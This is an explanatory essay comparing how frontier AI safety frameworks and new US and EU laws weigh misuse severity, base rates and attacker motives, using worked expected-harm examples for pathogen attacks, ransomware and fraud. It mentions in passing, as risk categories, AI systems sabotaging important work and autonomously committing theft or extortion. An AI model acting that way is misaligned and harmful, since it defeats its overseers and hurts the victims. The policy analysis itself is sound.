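# How frontier AI safety frameworks weigh the severity of misuse against attackers' motives and base rates

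## What are severity, base rates and motivation, and how do they combine into risk?

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI company names the dangerous capabilities its most advanced models might acquire and the safeguards each one calls for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such documents, lists them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The early frameworks were voluntary. Sixteen companies then agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, and a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers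 to do so.

Most frameworks use if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a listed capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model, and in some cases before it continues training. Each rule is based on a threat model, an account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. METR found that the three most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The first two are cases of misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people.

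The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives four criteria for including a risk in a framework in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). AI must add to the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there must be a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. How often people attempt to cause such harm is not one of the criteria. The Forum accepts that an unlikely risk can still be credible, and holds that catastrophic potential can justify including low-probability scenarios.

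A usage policy sets rules that a company's customers accept, while a framework binds the company itself by governing whether a model may go on sale and with what protections. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids fraud, scams, extortion, phishing and ransomware, along with spam, fake reviews, forged papers and plagiarism. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid much of the same, plus gambling for real money. A customer who breaks these rules may get a warning or lose the account. When someone uses a chatbot to write scam letters, the company can close the account, but its framework doesn't require it to hold back the model.

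Both companies describe this division themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to the usage policy and to research on societal impacts. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's wider safety measures cover many lesser harms, and the framework sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The division isn't strict. Biological weapons appear in both kinds of document, and METR notes that Cohere's framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written in response to new laws and published in May 2026, sets a much lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. In general, though, companies handle everyday crime with filters and account bans, and only a handful of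 dangers can delay a release.

### The terms, and two crimes to try them on

Pathogen attacks by lone actors and crimes for profit are at opposite ends of the range in both severity and frequency. In a lone-actor pathogen attack, one person makes or obtains a disease agent and releases it to kill as many people as possible. Such an attack could kill on an enormous scale, but hardly anyone attempts one. Crimes for profit include ransomware, in which a gang locks a company's files and demands a ransom, and fraud, in which a swindler talks victims out of their savings. Fraud happens every day, and most single cases do limited damage.

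Severity is how much damage an event does if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. A base rate helps estimate that likelihood. It is how often a kind of event occurs in a defined population and period, such as burglaries per thousand households per year. The choice of population matters because ten attacks a year looks negligible relative to the world's population but alarming relative to the number of people with the training to carry one out.

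The attempt rate is narrower. It is the share of people able to commit an act who try to in a given year, so it quantifies motive. A base rate of successful attacks mixes ability, willingness and luck. It could be low because many people want to commit the crime but lack the skill, or because many have the skill but almost nobody wants to commit the crime. The historical record could look identical in both cases, but an AI model that supplied the missing skill would be very dangerous in the first and would change much less in the second. Much of the disagreement about misuse is over which case is true.

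Uplift is how much an AI model increases the ability of a threat actor (a person or group who might misuse it). Companies measure this increase against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its threshold on novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what already exists, including other companies' models. A model could give large uplift against a 2021 baseline but add almost no marginal risk if a rival already sells an equally capable one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the marginal approach can lead to "risk creep", in which many small additions, each acceptable by itself, add up to a large increase over time.

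Expected harm ties these together. It is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over outcomes. For a crime, one can write it as a product of four terms:

yearly expected harm = people able to act × share who try × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers who model AI misuse use formulas similar to this one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines attackers and attempts into one figure for volume. Both versions count only people who attack, so they leave out those who could attack but don't want to. Splitting the number of attackers into the number of people able to attack and the share who try accounts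 for that group. The split is somewhat awkward for repeat offenders, such as a fraudster who may try thousands of times a year, because the formula then needs Murray and colleagues' extra term for attempts per offender.

### Where AI enters and where motive enters

To find what AI adds, Anterola and colleagues calculate the product with and without AI and subtract. AI can change any of the terms. It can increase the number of people able to act by teaching them skills they lacked, and it can make each attempt more likely to succeed. It can also increase scale, either because one offender makes more attempts or because each success does more damage. Murray and colleagues call these last two effects volume uplift and target uplift, where target uplift means that attackers can reach larger and better defended victims. Because the terms are multiplied, modest changes compound, and doubling all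 four would raise expected harm sixteenfold.

When an attack needs several steps in a row, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an amateur has an even chance at each of five steps, given success so far, the whole attack works about one time in 32. If AI lifts every step to 70 percent, it works about one time in six, although no single step has become easy. But if one step stays at 1 percent whatever the model does, the whole attack can't do better than 1 percent, which limits the uplift AI can give.

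Murray and colleagues applied their version to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made estimates for one of them over two rounds, and language models simulating experts helped fill in the rest. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of 2025 raised total risk above the no-AI baseline, and no single factor was the main driver across the set. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but the pattern of disagreement among the experts may be more informative. They differed far more over quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than over chances of success, partly because a probability has to stay between zero and one. Still, the terms closest to motive were among those the experts found hardest to agree on, even for cybercrime, where there is plenty of experience to draw on.

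In the formula, motive affects both the share of people who attempt an attack and the damage they cause, because it determines what they are trying to do. An extortionist has a reason to limit the damage, since the victim must still be able to pay, while someone who wants mass death has no such reason.

It is less clear whether AI also changes people's willingness to cause harm. A tool that makes a crime easier or makes it seem safer might tempt people who otherwise wouldn't try. The people who gain the ability through AI may also differ from those who already had it. Trained specialists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice. Amateurs may be more or less willing than specialists, and the past attempt rate doesn't show which.

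### A worked example

Take two invented crimes, with all damage in dollars so that they share a scale, and one attempt per offender per year.

| | Rare catastrophe | Common crime |
|---|---|---|
| People able to act | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who try in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Attempts per year | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Successes per year | 0.001 | 5,000 |
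| Damage per success | $1 trillion | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The catastrophe happens about once in a thousand years, the crime about fourteen times a day, and on this measure they are equally bad. (Whether a society should treat them as equally bad is a further question, which the arithmetic leaves open.)

Suppose the guess about the catastrophe's attempt rate is wrong by a factor of ten. If the true share is 1 in 100,000, expected harm is $10 billion a year and the catastrophe deserves ten times as much concern as the common crime. If it is 1 in 10 million, expected harm is $100 million a year and the common crime is ten times worse. Most people would describe all three shares as "almost nobody", but the expected harm that safeguards need to address is a hundred times greater at the highest share than at the lowest.

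Experience does little to narrow down the rate. The chance of twenty years passing without an attempt is about 98 percent at the lowest of the three rates, 82 percent at the middle rate and 14 percent at the highest. Such a period would therefore be evidence against the highest rate but would barely help distinguish the other two. A tenfold error in the rate of the common crime would be far easier to catch because thousands of people commit it every year, although victims who never report it make the count less accurate.

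Now suppose an AI model raises the number of people able to cause the catastrophe from 10,000 to 100,000. If the newcomers try as often per person as the original group, expected harm rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. If they try a tenth as often, it rises to only $1.9 billion. A company can run a trial to see whether its model helps an amateur with the work, but it has no comparable trial for how many amateurs would want to do it.

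### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Some industries limit risk itself by stating how likely a given harm may be, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death per plant per year is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI version might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause a stated amount of damage.

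A capability threshold specifies what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it can meaningfully help "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. In the formula, this help affects the number of people able to act and perhaps their chance of success. The threshold doesn't specify how many novices would try or how much damage they would do. In the same table, OpenAI adds that terror attacks would become significantly more likely and more frequent, but it gives no figure.

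Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict. They also argued that thresholds for different capabilities can unintentionally be set at quite different levels of risk, which can misdirect safety effort because it follows the thresholds. Murray and colleagues add that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it.

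There is still a good practical case for capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and that AI developers lack the failure data aviation regulators can draw on. Koessler and colleagues mostly agree, and they worry that a hard limit on risk would reward companies for producing low estimates. They advise defining limits on risk, using them to help set the capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

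The frameworks have moved a little in this direction. Google now defines its threshold for cyberattacks as enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it doesn't quantify that harm. When it judges residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place), it may also consider how often people have attempted such misuse. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates both severity and probability, but the tiers it publishes there still describe capabilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks but not Google's, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google's on the harm that would follow.

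They also tried to turn such wording into numbers. They could set up the whole calculation for cyberattacks, using their own illustrative values for many of the inputs, but found too little evidence to support any number for biology. A company that sets a capability threshold for pathogens is therefore relying on some guess about how many people would attempt an attack, whether or not it writes the guess down.

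## How severe must a harm be before a framework or a law covers it?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A bombing that kills forty people would not qualify, nor would a theft of $10 billion.

A harm that clears this bar doesn't automatically get a threshold. OpenAI keeps two lists of dangerous capabilities. It tests its frontier models for those on the first list, the Tracked Categories, before release, and a model that crosses a threshold there needs matching safeguards. The second list, the Research Categories, holds capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but that the company is still studying. To get onto the first list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

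1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, or at least not at that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of threat actor.
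5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI credits an earlier Meta framework with informing the list, which also resembles the Frontier Model Forum's four criteria. Neither list includes how often people attempt the harm. The closest criterion is "plausible", but it requires only that a path to the harm exists, however few people would take it.

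OpenAI writes in a footnote that experience with past models is useful evidence about existing risks, but that a net-new risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. That is reasonable, since waiting for a record of AI-assisted pathogen attacks would mean waiting for the first attack. But the longer a crime's record before AI, the harder it is to call the crime net new, so a high base rate can count against including it in the framework.

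### Three crimes and the five criteria

OpenAI's framework contains no worked examples, but its criteria are specific enough to apply to ransomware, mass fraud and a lone actor's pathogen attack. The verdicts below are interpretations of the framework's wording, and some are arguable.

| | Ransomware | Mass fraud | Pathogen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Partly |
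| Severe | Only in extreme cases | Only as a total over many victims | Yes |
| Net new | No, unless scale or cost counts | No, unless scale or cost counts | Yes, for amateurs |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate, but usually repairable | No | Irremediable |

The pathogen attack meets all five criteria, although two need explanation. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, so its harm isn't instantaneous, but it meets the fifth criterion by being irremediable, because nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release. The attack can also be net new even if the disease agent is known. States and skilled specialists could already make known agents in 2021, but an amateur making one would be new. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology accordingly concerns known threats in the hands of novices. In the expected-harm formula, the change is an increase in the number of people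 able to act. Their willingness to act isn't part of the test.

An ordinary ransomware attack fails the severity criterion because locking one company's files causes far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also fails the novelty criterion because gangs were extorting companies this way well before 2021. It is less clear whether the attack meets the fifth criterion, since the victim feels the damage immediately but can often restore the files from backups or rebuild the system. Only an extreme version would pass, such as an attack that shut down hospitals, power and payments across a country for weeks.

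OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the damage to come from one event, so the losses from mass fraud can be added together. If swindlers used AI voices to take $1,000 each from 200 million people, the total would be $200 billion, which is arguably severe. But the thefts would take months or years, and in that time banks could block payments, police could make arrests, and the AI company could close the swindlers' accounts. The harm would be neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, so the fifth criterion excludes it despite the enormous sum.

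OpenAI's fourth criterion, that a harm be "net new", is weaker than it looks. How much it excludes depends almost entirely on how one reads its parenthesis about scale, actor and cost. Telephone fraud is old, but in 2021 nobody could make a convincing, personal phone call to every pensioner in a country for a few cents a call. Much of AI-assisted crime is net new if a change in cost is enough, but hardly any of it is if the outcome itself has to be unprecedented. OpenAI doesn't specify how much cheaper or larger a crime must become to count.

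The 2021 baseline also means that a harm stays on the list even when rival companies' models can already help with it. OpenAI considers rivals separately, when deciding how strong its safeguards must be. It may relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, and judges that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

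### Why hacking gets in and fraud does not

Despite the novelty test, part of the case for tracking cyber capabilities rests on attacks that already happen. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI writes that such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". The danger would then come from the greater number of attacks, even if each one were ordinary.

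The "Critical" threshold, one level up, is closer to the framework's stated purpose. It applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's concern is that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems. In every category, the company distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which open a route with no ready precedent.

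The High threshold matters more for crimes committed for profit. A model that crosses it needs safeguards against misuse before outside customers can use it. Those safeguards can stop extortionists as well as saboteurs, because both need many of the same hacking skills, so a framework meant for much larger harms also gives some protection against intrusion for money. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

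The first model to reach a Critical threshold also did so in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had crossed the threshold, and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* that it had. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to revise the document before any of its models became Critical, but it had not yet done so when Astra did. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a new version that would combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the existing text dated back to 2023. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

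OpenAI's framework has no threshold for fraud, so a model could write flawless scam letters in forty languages and keep a victim's trust for months without crossing any of its thresholds. The first version of the framework included a fairly close category, persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying its risks don't fit the definition of severe harm. The company now handles persuasion with rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to trace where content came from.

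Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. He accepts that society has a part to play but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He points to the original Critical threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plainly do severe harm. OpenAI's argument works better for the persuasion people currently worry about, such as fake political accounts, than for that extreme case. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a Research Category, which is for dangers that don't yet meet all five criteria. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended at least that when it evaluated the argument.

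In the same revision, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category, despite the severity of the harm they could cause. It reasoned that much of the necessary expertise is secret and that a bomb-maker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. The secrecy affects whether the risk can be measured, since nobody can fully test an AI model's help with such a project outside a classified setting. The need for fissile material and equipment, however, makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Likelihood therefore does influence what OpenAI tracks, at least when physical obstacles make success improbable, but OpenAI makes no comparable argument about improbable motives.

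In the biology and chemistry category, OpenAI plans safeguards against both kinds of weapon but gives priority to biological tests, because a biological attack could do more damage. It then uses those results to judge the whole category. The footnote that sets this priority compares only potential severity, although a chemical attack might be easier or more common.

### Anthropic's move away from numbers

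Anthropic began with figures much like OpenAI's. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Under that version, according to GovAI, each level of capability called for protections that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Later versions adjusted the list of dangers. A revision in March 2025, for instance, added a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states (Anthropic, 2026).

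Anthropic completely rewrote its framework as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. In the current text, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause. Its examples are threats to human existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any legal definition with numerical thresholds.

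Taken literally, the examples set a higher bar than the old numbers. A chemical attack that killed 2,000 people would have met the 2023 description but would hardly destabilise the world. But these are only examples, and the policy's four actual thresholds are somewhat more concrete. Two of them concern weapons. The first applies to AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The second applies to AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. A footnote to the second describes these as weapons that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

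A threshold described in words avoids the false precision of a dollar cut-off, since nobody can predict the damage of a future attack to within a factor of ten. It also lets a company use its own judgement to respond to a danger that a numerical threshold would miss. But outsiders can't easily check that judgement. A critic can use OpenAI's figures to argue that a given fraud would exceed $200 billion, but they would first have to argue about what "catastrophic" means to apply Anthropic's wording.

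The other two thresholds concern AI systems that might sabotage important work and AI that automates research. No threshold in Anthropic's policy covers people who use a model for cyberattacks, so no amount of hacking ability would cross a misuse threshold by itself. OpenAI's most advanced model, by contrast, reached the top level of OpenAI's framework because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic's usage policy still forbids hacking. The company says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its most central measures and meet additional legal requirements in separate documents. One of these, the compliance framework it published for California's law in December 2025, covers cyber offence. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain in it how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. The dangers behind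 the four thresholds are the minimum, so it could add cyber misuse without rewriting the policy.

The meaning of being on the list has also changed since 2023. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. It expects these to meet the industry standard too, but doesn't guarantee it because attackers adapt.

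### How the companies compare

Google sets no figure either. When it revised its framework in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The revision also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies use similar language about severity, so that language alone can't explain why they made different choices.

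In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, this level triggers assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. A harm can therefore receive some attention under the framework before a model can cause the worst version of it. The framework still doesn't cover every common crime, because Google adds these levels only in some of the domains it already monitors.

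Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is about "severe, large-scale outcomes" and covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI. The table compares four documents from the other three companies.

| Document | How severe the harm must be | Misuse covered | Place of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Mentioned in the risk descriptions, absent from the five criteria |
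| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Estimated for weapons and cyberattacks, without published figures |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The most severe harms, in the plain meaning of "catastrophic" | Chemical and biological weapons | Developers should show that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
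| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe scale", without a figure | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Part of the cyber threshold, as expected harm. Past attempts may count when Google judges residual risk |

Likelihood appears in every row, but the companies use it only to describe what might happen after a model crosses a threshold, or to judge whether safeguards are good enough. None of the four documents has a rule that adds a harm because it is common. A company that follows these rules will carefully assess how probable a pathogen attack is, but may never do the same for investment scams, because scams aren't on the list of covered harms.

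The frameworks in METR's survey, including those of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, also mostly focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's is a partial exception because it addresses malware and child sexual exploitation, crimes that people already commit in large numbers.

### The laws and the single-incident clause

GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It goes further on enforcement and requires annual independent audits from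 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). As these duties grow, the definition of a covered harm matters more because it determines what a published framework must address.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the California act and the EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI defines a systemic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. This includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The figures and the quoted phrase come from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

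If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, these legal thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for financial damage. A bombing that killed sixty people would now count, if an AI model had materially helped with a type of weapon the act covers. So would a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, at least under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company works with two definitions of severe harm.

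Even the lower bar of $1 billion leaves out most fraud, because the harm must come from a "single incident". If swindlers using the same AI model steal $5,000 each from a million people, the losses total $5 billion. But each theft is a separate incident, so none reaches the bar, however many victims there are.

The law also treats the two invented crimes in the earlier worked example differently, although each had an expected harm of $1 billion a year. The rare catastrophe does $1 trillion in damage in one event, a thousand times the legal threshold. The common crime consists of 5,000 successes a year at $200,000 each, all far below the threshold. If AI made the common crime ten times more frequent, society would lose another $9 billion a year and the crime would still be outside the definition. The clause applies to deaths too, so fifty-one murders by separate killers would not meet the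 threshold that a single attack killing fifty-one people would.

Some cases are hard to classify as one incident or many. If a gang locks the files of 3,000 companies by breaking into one software supplier, that looks like a single incident, and the losses could easily pass $1 billion. Breaking into the same companies one by one looks like 3,000 incidents, although the victims are no better off. A single automated fraud campaign, planned by one group and run by one system, could arguably count as one incident too, though that would stretch the word. Even then, the more usual situation, in which thousands of unconnected swindlers use the same chatbot, wouldn't count as one.

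A second obstacle for crimes against property is that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists extortion and theft under loss of control, as things a model might do autonomously that would be crimes if a human did them. The California act uses nearly the same wording. Theft of $1 billion by a model acting by itself would therefore be covered by name, but theft of the same sum by a person using the model would be covered only if it fitted another category, most likely cyber offence. Persuading people to hand over their savings isn't a cyberattack, and OpenAI describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of elections and public opinion.

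OpenAI's tiers for cyber offence also rank routine crime low. Tier 1, the lowest, covers material help with active operations that use known methods, and its examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Tier 2 begins when a model gives small groups a substantial boost by removing bottlenecks to scale, a definition worded almost identically to the High threshold. A model that gave many gangs a little help with methods they already knew could stay in Tier 1 even as the total damage grew.

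European law is more open-ended. The AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. It refers to significant effects on the EU market and to harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The harm does not have to come from a single incident, so many small frauds could in principle qualify. But the Code of Practice directs developers to four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are also the four categories in OpenAI's document. Fraud is not among them, so the developer itself would have to identify it as a systemic risk.

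There are good reasons for a clause like California's. Telephones, email and bank transfers each play a part in well over $1 billion of fraud a year, so a law that added up every small loss would cover almost any widely used product. It would do little to single out the AI models that need special care. A single large event is also easier to investigate, because a regulator can ask whether one model materially contributed to one outcome. With a million small thefts, the regulator would have to estimate how many would have happened without the model.

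The drawback is that the clause leaves out volume uplift, one of the main ways AI can increase crime. Volume uplift means more attempts, which can't meet a single-incident threshold unless they are so closely linked that they count as one event. What Murray and colleagues call target uplift can push a crime over that threshold, since a bigger victim has more to lose.

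## What do the frameworks assume about who attacks and why?

The companies describe attackers mostly by their knowledge and resources. In biology, OpenAI distinguishes novices from experts, and for cyberattacks its Frontier Governance Framework refers to "small organizations".

Anthropic is more specific about training and money in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For the first weapons threshold, it gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. For the second, it describes a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

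The attacker in the second threshold has changed. In March 2025 it was a moderately resourced state programme, and by February 2026 it was any moderately resourced group, such as a team with expert backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026 to refer to a team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

None of these descriptions includes a motive or the number of people who fit. Anthropic doesn't claim that its stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, will stop sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target the company, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. That estimate of ten groups is one of the few headcounts Anthropic gives.

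Capability tests can't show how many people are willing to attack. In one test described in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, although every plan still contained critical failures. The trial is useful evidence about ability, but it can't measure willingness because all the participants were playing the part of attackers.

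Attackers' skill may also become a less reliable sign of how dangerous they are as AI supplies more of it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found people using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The company concluded that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk actors work less well because AI can link many parts of an attack together. If the same happened in biology, it would be harder to judge from people's training what they could do, and their intentions would matter more.

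In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic's investigators classify actors by motive, distinguishing those who are state-sponsored, financially motivated and politically motivated. They have an advantage over people who write thresholds because they examine real cases and can often see what the actor wanted.

### Anthropic's case for prioritising known weapons

The February Risk Report contains a much fuller argument than the policy does. For each threat, Anthropic sets out how much damage it could do, how likely it is and why it deserves priority. An appendix gives the criteria for choosing threats in the first place:

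- The threat combines high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage.
- AI clearly adds to the risk that other technologies and background conditions create.
- The scenario survives a comparison with history. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Some further considerations apply, such as whether there would be early warning signs.

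Anthropic explains the first criterion using expected damages, defined the same way as expected harm. It sometimes estimates these roughly and sometimes reasons informally. It also defends keeping the list short, arguing that focusing on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading the work over many.

Anthropic therefore considers base rates when it chooses which threats to focus on, while OpenAI's five criteria and the Frontier Model Forum's four don't include them. But the historical record gives little support for putting chemical and biological weapons first, since Anthropic acknowledges that terrorists have seldom used them and that casualties have been limited. The case for doing so has to rely on the exception, that AI will change the pattern.

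On known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic observes that people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, for motives that may or may not be known. It argues that they might kill far more people with such weapons, and that a sufficiently capable AI model could raise a novice to the level of an expert. Pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, so Anthropic holds that even a fairly modest increase in the risk should be a high priority. It adds that defences against these weapons are harder to build than defences against cyberattacks, and that there may be no warning.

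This is about as close as Anthropic comes to explaining attackers' motives. Anthropic assumes that some people who now attempt mass murder by other means would use a pathogen if they could, but offers no evidence about how many. Someone who wants to kill particular people, or to be seen killing, might not choose a disease that spreads for weeks among strangers.

Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could start a pandemic, arguing that the consequences would be bad enough to make expected harm substantial even if attempts are fairly rare. The arithmetic supports this over a wide range of rates. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of total harm to the United States. An attack that harmful would cost an average of $1 billion a year if it happened once every 16,000 years, but only $1 million a year if it happened once every 16 million years. Anthropic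 doesn't say which rate it thinks is closer, so it hasn't shown that the real rate is high enough to justify concern.

Chemical weapons rank lower because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, and each attack would give the authorities another chance to detect and stop them.

Anthropic gives much fuller evidence for the damage an attack would do than for its likelihood. It cites four sources on the economic cost of pandemics. It cites one paper, from GovAI, on how much AI raises the likelihood of an attack with known weapons, and calls the analysis preliminary. It also consulted experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on a Frontier Model Forum workshop, but it gives no estimates of the attempt rate from any of them.

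Anthropic acknowledges that test scores are hard to translate into real risk, and gives three reasons: the attackers' characteristics and skill are uncertain, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The company also promises to watch for changes in the number of potential attackers, although it doesn't give a starting figure.

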